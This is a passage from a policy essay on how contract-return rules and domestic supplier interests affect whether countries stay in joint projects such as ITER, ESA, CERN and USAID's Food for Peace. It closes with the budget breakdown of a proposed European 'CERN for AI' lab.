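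The shortfall in American funding hurts the other partners more than American suppliers. In fiscal 2025 the American budget included $56 million in cash for the ITER Organization. The department's schedule shows no new cash for 2026 and none in the request for 2027, although $703 million of the promised cash is still outstanding. The money still budgeted goes to hardware that American companies and laboratories make. The partners lose the part of the contribution that pays for assembling the reactor, just as the parts are arriving.

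One would expect a domestic constituency to defend an in-kind project this way. A supplier in Tennessee or Maine has a reason to fight for its own order, but not for the wages of welders in France. If its lobbying succeeds, it can keep a country building components for a machine that the country's partners can't afford to assemble.

In-kind contributions also give members a reason to be patient with one another, because they need parts from each other. Russia was still a member in 2026, more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The agreement has no procedure for expelling anyone, and Russia had signed up to make one of the ring-shaped magnets, the upper ports of the vessel and much of the switching equipment for the power supply. If Russia had paid in cash, the others could in principle have split its share of the bill. To replace its components, they would have had to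 find new factories, test them and wait. This dependence may keep a government in the project even if it doesn't care what its own suppliers want, but it also lets any member delay all the others.

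## The European Space Agency: contracts in proportion to contributions

ITER's members mostly supply components, so they spend most of their money at home. Members of the European Space Agency pay in cash, and ESA returns the money to their industries as contracts under its geographic return rule. ESA and the organisations before it have always had some version of this rule. ESA also lists what each member pledges to each optional programme, so we can compare what governments pay for with where the work goes.

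### How ESA measures a fair share

According to ESA, about 20 percent of members' money pays for mandatory activities, mainly space science and basic technology research. Every member must contribute to these based on its gross domestic product. The other 80 percent pays for optional programmes, such as rockets, Earth observation, telecommunications and human spaceflight. Members choose which to join and how much to pledge, mostly when their ministers meet every three years or so. A country can therefore drop out of most of what ESA does and still be a member.

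A country that pays 5 percent of the contributions and receives 4 percent of the contract value has a return coefficient of 4/5, or 0.8. ESA aims for a coefficient of 1 for every member. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so the average coefficient, weighted by contributions, is always 1, and one country can be above 1 only if another is below it.

European Spaceflight reports that in practice all members get a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. They can't all have coefficients in that range, so the figure is probably either the minimum that ESA achieves for everyone or a comparison of euros received with euros paid. The second would make sense because ESA also has to pay its own staff. If it spent 85 cents of each euro on contracts (an invented figure), a country with a coefficient of 1 would get back 85 cents for each euro it paid.

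The detailed rules are in an annex to ESA's convention, reproduced in JAXA's *Annex V*. ESA first multiplies the value of each contract by a factor for its technological interest. The ESA Council, which is made up of the member states, sets this factor. If the factor for a building were 0.5, for example, a €10 million building would count as €5 million. The weighting helps a country that wants to train its engineers, but it is less useful to a politician who wants jobs, because a building site may employ more people than a laboratory for the same money.

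ESA also has to decide which country a firm belongs to. It considers where the firm has its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where it will do the work. ESA audits companies to check this, especially subsidiaries and firms in countries whose return is too low.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every three years. The convention sets a minimum of 0.8, which the Council can raise but can't lower. If a country is below the minimum at a review, ESA's Director General must propose measures that would correct this within a year and follow the normal procurement rules. If the country is still below the minimum after that year, correcting the shortfall takes precedence over those rules, so ESA can choose a worse or more expensive bid because of the bidder's nationality.

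### Making up a deficit

Suppose ESA has placed €9 billion of contracts over three years and will continue to place €3 billion a year. A country that pays 5 percent of the contributions has received 4 percent of the contracts by value, or €360 million, which is €90 million less than its proportional share. The table shows what share of the new work its firms would need to make up the shortfall if the country keeps paying 5 percent.

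| Target coefficient | Time allowed | New work needed | Share of all new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | One year | €216 million | 7.2% |
| 1 | One year | €240 million | 8% |
| 1 | Three years | €540 million | 6% |

To bring the coefficient up to 1 within a year, the country's firms would have to win 60 percent more than their normal share. A small country with a few specialised firms may not be able to do that much work. A coefficient of exactly 0.8 would not have required any correction under the convention's original minimum, but by 1996 the Council had raised the minimum to 0.96.

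Sweden and Switzerland were below 0.96 at the end of 1996. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) valued their missing contracts at 33 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. Ministers decided that countries with a surplus of more than 10 million ECU would cover this amount in proportion to their surpluses. They also agreed to end the cumulative statistics that ESA had kept since 1972 and start again in 2000, so that old imbalances wouldn't restrict new programmes.

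### Why a minister might pay more

A pledge to ESA looks a lot like spending on domestic industry to a finance ministry, which can expect most of the money to reach firms that employ people at home. The firms know this too. Before the 2025 ministerial meeting, an ESA brochure described the €16.9 billion that members had pledged in 2022 as leading to contracts and revenue for European industry. After the meeting, Proespacio, the Spanish space industry's association, presented the result as a success for Spain in *ESA’s Ministerial in Bremen provided a decisive boost for Europe* (2026).

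In the American cases, firms need to persuade members of Congress, who vote on a project's money every year. ESA's members settle most of their pledges at one meeting every three years or so, so firms can concentrate their lobbying on a few ministers just before it. This should make lobbying more effective, but a government that decides against a programme at the meeting may not reconsider it for three years.

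At the November 2025 meeting in Bremen, ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, proposed a budget of €22.254 billion and ministers approved €22.070 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the pledges to each optional programme. In several programmes, one country pays for half or more of the work. The table's last column gives that country's share of FutureEO, a general Earth observation programme that nearly every member supports.

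| Programme | Largest contributor | Share of pledges | Same country's share of FutureEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCA+ (Earth observation) | Spain | 100% | 6% |
| New engine for the Vega rocket | Italy | 87% | 19% |
| Moonlight (services for lunar missions) | Italy | 55% | 19% |
| Support for operating Ariane 6 | France | 53% | 14% |

These countries put much more money into programmes in which their own firms have a leading role. Vega's main manufacturer is Italian, for instance, and much of the work on Ariane is in France. The pledges can't show whether industry lobbied for the money, because a government that wants a national rocket will both pay for it and make sure it has firms to build it. ESCA+ is hardly a joint project, since Spain is paying the full €325 million.

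Even with the rule, members pledged €2.98 billion for exploration, about a fifth less than the €3.77 billion ESA wanted. Members also moved money between programmes. Britain shifted €78 million (in 2019 prices) from TRUTHS, a climate satellite mission, to other Earth observation programmes. Luxembourg shifted €24 million from ADRIOS, a mission to remove debris from orbit, to optical communications.

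ESA's list doesn't include reasons for these moves, but the moves show that a country can withdraw from a project without much change in its total contribution to ESA. Geographic return does little to prevent this, because the country can expect a proportional share of the work in whichever programme it joins next. In the support model's terms, ESA's other programmes offer the replacement spending.

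### What the rule costs

A company that leads a bid for an ESA contract must choose its partners partly by nationality. ESA tells bidders to match each country's share of the work to its share of the programme's funding, and some invitations to bid allow only firms from named countries. A satellite builder might have to pass over its usual antenna supplier because the supplier's country isn't paying for the programme. As at ITER, choosing suppliers this way can lead to duplicate factories.

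ESA can't easily concentrate the work in fewer factories either. Under its convention, it needs the consent of a firm's own government to exclude the firm from bidding in a field for reasons of industrial policy, and that government has little reason to agree.

The best-known critic is Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the EU in 2024. He argued that Europe's rocket programmes had failed to respond to global changes in technology. In a passage quoted in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, he blamed complex decision-making, geographic return and the lack of a preference for European suppliers, but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

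Ariane 6, Europe's main heavy rocket, was late, and in Bremen twelve countries pledged €1.02 billion to support its operation. Not all of this delay and expense can be attributed to geographic return. A rocket that flies only a few times a year has high costs per launch wherever its parts come from, and engineers also had to get Ariane 6's new engines and launch pad working. Measuring the cost of the rule would require comparing the price of the team a company chose with the price of the team it would have chosen freely, and the second price usually doesn't exist.

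ESA replies that members would pay less without the rule. After a Council meeting in December 2024, Aschbacher called it "a very fundamental rule" and said members strongly supported it. *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry association Eurospace, describes reform as a delicate balance between speeding up procurement and protecting the investments of member states, especially newer ones.

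Suppose the rule makes each euro buy 15 percent less than it would in open competition. ESA would still achieve more with the rule if scrapping it would reduce contributions by more than 15 percent. The two sides would therefore have to disagree about how much the rule wastes or how much contributions would fall without it. Neither number is known, but large falls in contributions are easy to imagine for optional programmes, since a country can reduce its pledge to zero.

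ESA receives a lot of money that doesn't depend on its rule of awarding contracts in proportion to contributions. According to the International Bar Association's *Change for European space institutions*, the EU contributes more to ESA's budget than any single member state. ESA manages satellite programmes for the EU, and a separate agreement for each programme determines how industry takes part. But the EU is buying services it needs, such as navigation, and has no national industry to favour within Europe. Its payments are therefore weak evidence of what Portugal or Norway would pay if their firms had no guaranteed share of the contracts.

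### Adjusting the payments instead of the work

A country's return coefficient can rise because the country gets more work or because it pays less. Under ESA's proposed reform, called fair contribution or fair return, companies would first form the teams they want and compete for the contract. ESA would then adjust each country's payment to match the work its firms had won.

Suppose that three countries each pledge €100 million to a programme, and that the best team would give their firms €130 million, €100 million and €70 million of work. (The example ignores ESA's own costs.)

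| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the best team | €130m | €100m | €70m |
| Work and payment under strict geographic return | €100m | €100m | €100m |
| Work and payment under fair contribution | €130m | €100m | €70m |
| Work and payment under the 1997 limits | €120m | €100m | €80m |

The last row follows a scheme that ministers adopted in the 1997 ESA resolution. For new optional development programmes, each country would get work worth at least 80 percent of its pledge, and its payment would match the value of that work, up to 120 percent of the pledge. In the example, the team would have to move only €10 million of work from Country A to Country C, instead of €30 million.

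Every country in the example ends up with a coefficient of 1 under all three systems, but different people bear the uncertainty. Under strict geographic return, the companies have to rearrange their teams, while under fair contribution, Country A's finance ministry has to find another €30 million after the competition. The 1997 resolution therefore called for procedures that would disturb national budget plans as little as possible, and it did not oblige countries to take part if the winning bid cost more than the total pledges.

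Fair contribution would probably also weaken protection against withdrawal in some countries. Country C pays less because its firms did badly, so it has fewer firms with a stake in the programme and less reason to join the next phase. Country A has more firms to defend the programme, but it also pays more. Strict geographic return keeps some work in every paying country, even where local firms aren't the best.

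In June 2024, ESA announced that it would test the new approach on pilot projects (Space Intel Report). It planned to start with launch contracts and then satellite building (Advanced Television, *ESA introduces Fair Return structure*, 2024). In December 2024, a working group of member states, companies and ESA managers also recommended simplifying the existing rule, with broader, more flexible programmes and fewer separate returns to balance.

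In *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, de Selding reported that some people in the industry doubted that governments would accept fair return. He described a version in which companies would choose their best team first but might have to change subcontractors later. That would bring back some of the old constraint after the competition, when changing a supplier is more expensive.

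### The European Launcher Challenge

The first big test was the European Launcher Challenge, which helps new companies build rockets to compete with Ariane. In July 2025 ESA shortlisted five companies: Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg (RFA) from Germany, MaiaSpace from France, PLD Space from Spain and Orbex from Britain. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled* (2025) set a target of €169 million for each, to pay for launches between 2026 and 2030 and a demonstration of a more capable rocket.

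Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, had said the bids would face no geographic return constraints. But member states would decide which companies to fund. Payload's *ESA Selects Finalists For European Launch Challenge* reported that each company's money would come from the country where it had its headquarters, and warned that this could be a problem for the two German companies.

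ESA officials expected pledges of about €400 million, enough to fund two of the companies fully, according to The Space Review. Members pledged €902 million. The table combines ESA's list of the pledges made in Bremen with the contracts in ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026).

| Company | Home country | Pledged in November 2025 | Share from home country | Contract signed in August 2026 |
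|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | Germany | €205.7m | 86% | €197.8m |
| RFA | Germany | €190.5m | 95% | €186.9m |
| MaiaSpace | France | €184.2m | 97% | None |
| PLD Space | Spain | €169.1m | 99.9% | €158.9m |
| Orbex | Britain | €34.9m | 62% | None |
| No company chosen | | €117.8m | | |

About 93 percent of the money that governments assigned to specific companies came from the company's own country. Most of the exceptions also make sense as industrial return. Norway pledged €25 million to Isar, which launches from Andøya in Norway. Britain pledged €10 million to RFA, which plans to launch from Shetland, and Denmark pledged €8 million to Orbex, which had operations there.

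The Launcher Challenge relaxed the rule for subcontractors, but governments still followed it when they chose the main companies. They also assigned the money before the companies submitted their final proposals in April 2026, whereas fair contribution is supposed to settle payments after the competition. ESA's evaluation had some effect, since the three signed contracts came to €543.6 million, about 4 percent less than the pledges for those companies. But each company already had its own government's money, so it isn't surprising that all three won contracts.

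The result supports ESA's claim that governments pay more when the money goes to their own firms, and is probably the best recent evidence for it, because the pledges were more than twice what ESA expected. But the forecast may have been too low. Governments had also just had a period with no European rocket in service, and they were more worried than before about depending on American rockets.

Competition suffered, however, because governments kept all five companies in the contest. ESA had expected to select only two or three, according to Bird & Bird's *ESA extends deadline for European Launcher Challenge proposals*. Europe may not have enough satellites to launch to sustain four or five small rockets. If it doesn't, the domestic groups that secured the extra €500 million will want further support for companies that can't survive without it.

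Britain's contribution is the closest thing in the Launcher Challenge to a country withholding payment because it had no domestic return. Britain pledged €144 million, of which it assigned €21.7 million to Orbex, €10 million to RFA and the other €112.3 million to no company. In February 2026 Orbex stopped operating in Britain after failing to find new investors or a buyer, according to *ESA выделило €543,6 млн 3 европейским ракетным компаниям* (2026), a Russian news report.

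A month later, ESA officials said that nearly €140 million of the programme's money was unassigned and could be lost, according to ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo*. Nearly all of this must have been British. The British money was still unassigned when ESA signed the first contracts in August, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*.

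Orbex's closure can't fully explain this, because Britain hadn't assigned most of the money to any company even in November 2025, when Orbex was still in business. British ministers may have already doubted Orbex or wanted to see the final proposals first. But if they had wanted new European rockets regardless of who built them, they could have given the money to any of the other four companies. A government that pays to support one national company gives generously while that company survives, but the rest of the programme can't count on the money if the company fails.

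In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the Launcher Challenge's new approach produces better rockets. According to de Selding's *ESA Awards $634 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* (2026), none of the three companies with contracts had reached orbit when they signed, though all had originally promised to do so in 2026. They have until the end of 2027 to reach orbit, and ESA pays them only as they meet agreed milestones. Dagens PS's *543 miljoner euro till tre raketbolag* reports that private money must also cover at least 40 percent of the cost of upgrading each rocket.

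MaiaSpace was still negotiating its contract in late October. *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that the talks were complicated because MaiaSpace was the only one of the four remaining companies to ask for launch contracts instead of money for technical development. ESA's ministers will hold an interim meeting in Rome on 15 December, mainly about space exploration, but the next full round of pledges isn't until 2028. *ESA outlines 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions* (The Brussels Times) describes the preparations. Governments will therefore probably know which of the new rockets work before they next decide how much to pay for them.

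### CERN's weaker rule

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has kept most of its members for decades without promising them proportional contracts. Its members pay in cash according to their national income and can't choose which parts of the programme to fund. When CERN buys equipment, it normally chooses the cheapest bid that meets the specification.

CERN tracks each member's industrial return and gives some help to firms from countries where it is low. CERN can invite such a firm to match the lowest bid and win the contract, but only if the firm's original bid was within 20 percent of the lowest. Suppose a firm from a country with a high return bids 1 million Swiss francs for a set of pumps, and a firm from a country with a low return bids 1.15 million. The second firm can have the order if it accepts 1 million. CERN pays no more than it would have otherwise, although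 some firms may stop bidding if they expect to lose contracts this way.

Proportional return evidently isn't necessary for lasting membership. CERN has a weaker rule than ESA, yet it has about twice as many members now as the 12 states that founded it in 1954. ESA has grown from 10 founding members to 23 since 1975, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*. CERN has still had occasional crises, such as in 2009, when Austria announced that it would leave but soon changed its mind.

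CERN also has advantages that many joint projects lack. It asks its members for far less money than ESA does, and physicists have no alternative to its largest accelerator. University physicists in every member state therefore have a strong reason to defend membership, even if no local firm has sold CERN anything. Space agencies have users too, but a government can buy a weather satellite or a launch elsewhere.

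ESA's mandatory 20 percent is its closest equivalent to CERN's budget, because every member has to pay it as long as it belongs to the agency. Proportional contracts probably matter more for the optional 80 percent, where governments decide every few years how much to give. For example, Britain stayed in ESA after it left the EU, but its membership didn't oblige it to find another company for its €112 million.

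## How members leave despite the contracts

Britain's departure from the European Union ended its participation in ITER, although British companies had won around £500 million of contracts there. It did not affect Britain's membership of ESA. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, although contractors, universities and farmers in many states depended on its money. Austria's science minister tried to take his country out of CERN in 2009 but failed within eleven days, and companies played little visible part in the reversal. Contracts therefore seem insufficient to keep a country in a project, and not always necessary.

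### Britain and ITER

Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear research community that holds Europe's membership, and was never itself one of the seven members. British firms could bid for work from Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency. By 2010 British industry ranked third in contracts won, with well over £100 million, according to a news item from ITER (2010). By February 2020 the total was around £500 million, for work such as remote handling and plasma heating, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Reactors* (2020).

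Britain left Euratom along with the EU in January 2020, and later that year its firms lost the right to bid for ITER work. The two sides had agreed that Britain could rejoin the research programme as an associate, but a dispute about trade with Northern Ireland held this up for more than two years. Research Professional News' *Scientists across the country frozen out of Euratom fusion energy collaborations* reports that, during the delay, only 10 of the 255 contracts involving Britain that Fusion for Energy had placed between 2009 and 2020 were still active. All 32 British universities in EUROfusion, the European research consortium, had dropped out. The 21 British scientists employed at ITER would have to change nationality to renew their contracts.

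In September 2023 Britain agreed to rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but not Euratom. The government promised up to £650 million for British fusion research by 2027 and said its choice matched the preferences of the country's fusion sector (ITER, 2023). The European Commission said Britain had concluded that its industry's long absence from ITER could not be reversed.

The sector had asked for both the national money and a link to ITER. The Fusion Industry Association's *Statement of support for the UK Government's new fusion development and commercialisation* (2023) welcomed the £650 million and asked the government to keep paying for scientific work with EUROfusion and to seek a direct relationship with ITER, perhaps as an "independent full partner". Ian Chapman, then head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the government's fusion research body, welcomed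 the certainty but said Britain had a huge amount to gain from being in ITER. Nick Walkden, the association's UK director, said in Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) that the decision "might have been very different" if British firms had still been able to bid.

Walkden's explanation fits the support model. The £500 million was in the past, and by 2023 most of ITER's components already had a manufacturer. British firms could therefore expect very little from rejoining, while the national programme offered them new money. Walkden's association represents private fusion companies, which would gain from a national programme whatever happened to ITER, so its welcome doesn't prove that ITER's former suppliers felt the same. Unlike ITER, Horizon Europe still had some money that British organisations could bid for during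 the dispute, and Britain rejoined it. But Horizon also had many more people to argue for it, because it covers every field of research and awards new grants each year.

### What the replacement money bought

The government had started to build an alternative to ITER before British firms lost access to it. The ministerial answer that gave the £500 million figure also announced £220 million for the first phase of STEP, a prototype fusion power plant. Chapman later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2022) that STEP was a British programme, not a European or international one.

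UKAEA's *Fusion Futures Industry Capability End of Year Impact Report FY24/25* (2025) describes the £650 million package as a strategic replacement for Euratom membership. The UK Government set aside up to £200 million of it for a facility to test the fusion fuel cycle. Staying out of Euratom let Britain almost double its fusion research budget, according to Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU’s Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to ‘almost double’ fusion*.

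Money for suppliers has arrived slowly. The part of the package meant to build up industry had committed £24.3 million to companies by the spring of 2026, according to UKAEA's *Fusion Futures Industry Capability Impact Report 2026* (2026). Of this, £14.9 million was committed in the second year, when 215 contracts were placed. If those contracts account for that money, they averaged about £69,000 each. British firms had been winning about £40 million a year from ITER, and this part of the programme has given them about £12 million a year. That comparison understates the government's support, because companies can also win work from STEP and the new test facilities, but a firm that lost its ITER business in 2020 still had to wait a long time for replacement work.

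The larger sums came in March 2026, when the government, by then Labour instead of Conservative, set out how it would spend more than £2.5 billion on fusion over five years. World Nuclear News' *Key contracts awarded in UK fusion programme* lists £1.3 billion for the next phase of STEP, in partnership with industry, and £110 million for wider industry support. The minister said the package addressed "the asks of industry" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When a country decides to stay out, replacement spending evidently doesn't have to match the lost contracts yet, as long as firms believe it will come.

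The sector had also wanted a link to ITER but did not get one. Britain asked for an outside partnership like Australia's, but the EU insisted that Britain rejoin Euratom first, according to illuminem's summary of a Financial Times report. When a Euratom official seemed to invite Britain back in 2024, the government stood by its decision and said private investment would be a cheaper route to commercial reactors (Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*).

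Britain's place in ESA and CERN was safer than its place in ITER because both organisations have their own conventions and neither is part of the EU. Leaving the EU therefore didn't affect British membership, and a government that wanted to leave either organisation would have had to decide to do so and give notice. To get back into ITER, ministers had to make a decision, negotiate terms and find the money, and Britain stayed out if they did nothing. British space firms may well have fought to stay in ESA if Brexit had threatened Britain's membership, but they didn't need to.

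### Austria and CERN

Austria also offered replacement spending, but the money would have gone to different people. On 7 May 2009 its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN. Austria's contribution of €16 million a year was only about 2 percent of CERN's budget, but it was 70 percent of the ministry's spending on international cooperation in the natural sciences. Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and five smaller international projects, including a telescope, an X-ray laser and a network of tissue banks, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009).

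Physicists would have received little of this, and they organised within days. Their petition had more than 20,000 signatures after a week, which Walter Kutschera, a retired nuclear physicist, said was about a hundred times the number of particle physicists in Austria. After two weeks it had 32,461. Other scientists had mixed feelings. Helga Kromp-Kolb, a climate researcher, argued that science had more important problems than CERN's, and people working on other international projects worried about their own funding, according to Die Presse's *CERN* (2009).

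Austrian companies stood to lose business if Austria left CERN. Spiegel and Ellmeier (2009), in *Hahn’s False Move*, counted more than 30 CERN-funded projects at Austrian firms. The insurer Uniqa covered the health insurance of CERN's employees, and a Viennese physicist claimed that its revenue from this was 2.5 times Austria's contribution to CERN, which would put the revenue at €40 million a year. Most of an insurer's revenue goes on paying claims, so Uniqa's profit must have been far smaller. Die Presse's *Was spricht für und was gegen die Mitgliedschaft?* (2009) listed these contracts as one of three arguments for membership. But the accounts of Austria's reversal by Physics Today, the American embassy and Hahn himself don't credit any company with bringing it about.

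The petition did not persuade the ministry either. Its spokesman responded to the protests by saying that the ministry needed to explain its plans better, and that talks with CERN would be about limiting the damage of leaving. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said that ministers from his party, the Social Democrats, would not vote to withdraw. They governed in coalition with Hahn's conservative People's Party, and the cabinet had to be unanimous, so the proposal failed before it could reach parliament.

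Faymann said that leaving would damage Austria's international reputation. US Embassy Vienna's *Austrian Government Scraps Plan to Leave CERN* (2009), a cable to Washington, suggested that he had also realised late how much leaving would cost. Critics estimated the cost at about €100 million, mainly for Austria's share of the new accelerator and the pensions and health insurance of its staff at CERN. That is more than six years of contributions. If the figure was right, leaving would have freed no money for Hahn's other projects until about 2017. An earlier cable, US Embassy Vienna's *Austrian Scientists Rally Against Proposed CERN Withdrawal* (2009), reported a similar warning from CERN's finance manager.

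Hahn also faced opposition inside his own party from Erwin Pröll, the powerful governor of Lower Austria. The province was planning MedAustron, a cancer centre that would treat patients with particle beams from an accelerator. Under a contract signed in 2007, about 20 Austrians would spend two to three years at CERN learning to build the accelerator, and Pröll expected the centre to create 1,100 skilled jobs (Amt der Niederösterreichischen Landesregierung's *Vertragsunterzeichnung* (2007)). CERN was supplying the province with knowledge rather than buying anything from it. The province would have had great difficulty getting that knowledge elsewhere, and Hahn had no replacement to offer.

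A few days later, Hahn blamed the governor and the chancellor in an interview with Der Standard, *Ich muss mir Illuminati anschauen!* (2009). He said he had hoped to negotiate a lower contribution and already had meetings arranged with CERN, but that bargaining was pointless once CERN knew Austria would stay. The announcement may therefore have been partly a threat. Coalition politics probably mattered too. Spiegel and Ellmeier suggest that Hahn's party was retaliating for a quarrel over teachers' working hours, and a Social Democratic chancellor had little reason to save a conservative minister from embarrassment.

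Politicians reversed Austria's decision to leave CERN after scientists had made it a public embarrassment. Industry seems to have contributed an argument but little pressure. Contracts were apparently not needed to keep Austria in, but the sum at stake was small enough for the chancellor to give way without reopening the whole budget. Scientists can't always prevent an exit. Spain left CERN in 1969 and did not return until 1983.

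### USAID and the farmers

President Trump and Elon Musk announced on 3 February 2025 that they were closing USAID, and no American politician had a veto like Faymann's. Fleck and Kilby had found that the agency's contracts won few votes in the House, but the more immediate problem for contractors and universities in 2025 was that the administration did not ask Congress to vote before announcing the closure.

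Farmers had a stake in Food for Peace, a USAID programme that had shipped American crops to hungry people abroad since the 1950s. The shipments stopped almost overnight. Merrill Nielsen, a Kansas farmer, says in Nebraska Public Media's *Trump targeted an international food aid program* (2026) that crop prices fell at once because traders expected the unsold grain to sit in storage.

Eight days after the announcement, Tracey Mann, a Kansas Republican, and about half a dozen other lawmakers from farming states proposed moving Food for Peace to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the press release for the proposal, Mann also praised Trump's promise to cut waste (Vigersky, 2026, *Trump's Revamped Food for Peace Bypasses the Countries Closest to Famine*). He was trying to save a programme that mattered to his district, but he did not object to closing the agency that ran it.

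The rescue succeeded in December 2025, when an agreement between government departments, supported by Congress, gave the programme to USDA. Its first $452 million, released in February 2026, could buy only American-grown food. Under USAID the programme had sometimes bought food near the people who needed it, or given them money. Local buying is often cheaper, but it had angered some American growers. Chris Tanner, president of the Kansas Association of Wheat Growers, complained that it meant buying grain from their competitors. The farmers therefore recovered their sales on better terms than before.

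Supporters and critics disagree about whether the programme still does its humanitarian job. Supporters point out that USDA already ran two food aid programmes that buy American crops, and Tanner said farmers wanted to feed people and thought the move would protect the programme from politics. Critics object first to where the food goes. USDA chose seven countries and has not explained its list, which left out Sudan when it was in its third year of famine. Vigersky, a former humanitarian adviser to the US ambassador to the United Nations, accepts that five of the seven need emergency food but says El Salvador and Rwanda don't. Both have agreed to take migrants deported by the United States, and Dina Esposito, who ran Food for Peace from 2010 to 2016, infers that USDA had reasons other than hunger for choosing them.

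The critics also doubt that USDA can run the programme well. The department did not hire the specialists who used to run it, and in May 2026 it was looking for a contractor to write an instruction manual. In a second round of grants, worth $357 million, it required aid groups to spend half the money on American food and freight. A group with a $10 million grant would have at most $5 million left for local trucks, warehouses and checks against theft, which are often the most expensive part. Vigersky and Esposito both worked on aid under the old system and may be inclined to defend it, but the choice of countries and the spending rule are matters of record. Food for Peace still feeds people in real need, but it seems to do so less well than before, partly because of the requirements that please its domestic supporters.

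Even this success may not last. The White House proposed no funding for the programme in the next fiscal year, and in July the programme's supporters were trying to make its place at USDA permanent through the farm bill.

USAID is an imperfect comparison for a treaty project, because the United States could close it without breaking an agreement with other members, and no partner was waiting for an American component. Leaving ITER would damage diplomatic relations and bring a bill for the rest of construction, so the speed of USAID's closure probably overstates how easily a government could leave such a project. Farmers could also more easily protect their sales without defending the agency than most suppliers could, since another department can buy the same wheat. But USAID had existed for more than sixty years and its money reached nearly every state, whereas a new joint project would start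 with much weaker domestic support.

### Four ways past a lobby, and what might block them

Replacement spending makes withdrawal easier when it reaches the people who would otherwise resist. It did in Britain, and NASA's Moon base did much the same for the firms and centres that had been working on Gateway. In Austria the money would have gone to other scientists, and the physicists fought the withdrawal. A government can also offer less once firms have delivered their parts, as several American suppliers to ITER have.

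A large exit charge could block this route by using up the money a government would need for the replacement. Among these cases, a charge may have helped only in Austria, and the embassy was guessing at Faymann's motives in its cable. ITER's agreement has a similar charge, but it applies only to members, so it didn't cover Britain, which had taken part only through Euratom. A project could also give each member something that money can't easily replace. The training for MedAustron did this for Lower Austria, and it led a governor to oppose a minister of his own party.

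When the executive acts alone, a lobby has no vote to influence. Trump and Musk closed USAID this way, and NASA paused Gateway. The remedy is to require someone else's consent before a government can leave. Austria's rule of cabinet unanimity did this and is the clearest example in these cases of a safeguard that worked, but CERN's own rules did not require it. A new project's founding agreement could make a notice of withdrawal invalid unless the member's parliament had approved it, but these cases don't show whether that would work.

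A long notice period would also help, because it gives opponents of a withdrawal time to reverse it. Hahn's plan left CERN membership in force until the end of 2010, and his opponents needed only eleven days to defeat it. But neither safeguard would stop a government from staying a member and ceasing to pay. To guard against that, members would have to deposit perhaps a year or two of contributions in advance, and governments that budget annually would be reluctant to agree.

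Britain left ITER as part of a larger political break, in which fusion contracts were far too small to matter. Separate membership can prevent this kind of exit, as it did for Britain in ESA and CERN. A project could also let firms keep bidding while governments negotiate. Walkden's remark suggests that this might have kept Britain in ITER, though he made it after Britain had left, and nobody tried the idea.

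Separate membership has a drawback for the other partners. ITER lost no member when Britain left, because Britain had taken part through Euratom, and a Fusion for Energy spokesman told Science|Business that the decision had no effect on Europe's financial contribution. If Britain had been a full member with its own magnets to deliver, it would have been harder for it to leave by accident, but its exit would have damaged the project far more.

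Party loyalty is the hardest of the four to design against. Placing contracts in areas that support different parties should help, because some of the legislators with a stake will then be free to oppose the government. The campaign for Food for Peace had supporters in both parties, but it began after USAID was already closing and saved only the part that farmers cared about. Pröll did oppose his own party's minister, perhaps because Lower Austria needed CERN itself, whereas the buying of Kansas wheat could move to another department. It is harder for loyal legislators to save the local work and abandon the rest of a project if the local work is useless on its own.

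## Chips and data centres: where a joint AI lab's money would go

A legislator who wants to protect local work can abandon the rest of a project if someone else has a use for that work. A joint AI lab would spend most of its money on chips and data centres, which many other buyers also want. No such lab exists, so estimates of what it would buy have to come from proposals.

### The "CERN for AI" proposal

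In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Proposals for a large European effort of this kind have ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion, according to *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The report's own proposal would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. It would have one hub for researchers and one to five for computing, with about 200,000 GB200 "superchips" from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models.

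A 2025 follow-up, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, repeated the estimate. The lab's first members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The EU, the member countries and private companies would provide most of the money, and the lab could earn more by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

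The 2024 report breaks the budget down as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 superchips | €13 billion | 41% |
| Networking between chips | €5 billion | 16% |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion | 21% |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 14% |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| Other operations | €1 billion | 3% |
| Total | €31.5 billion | 100% |

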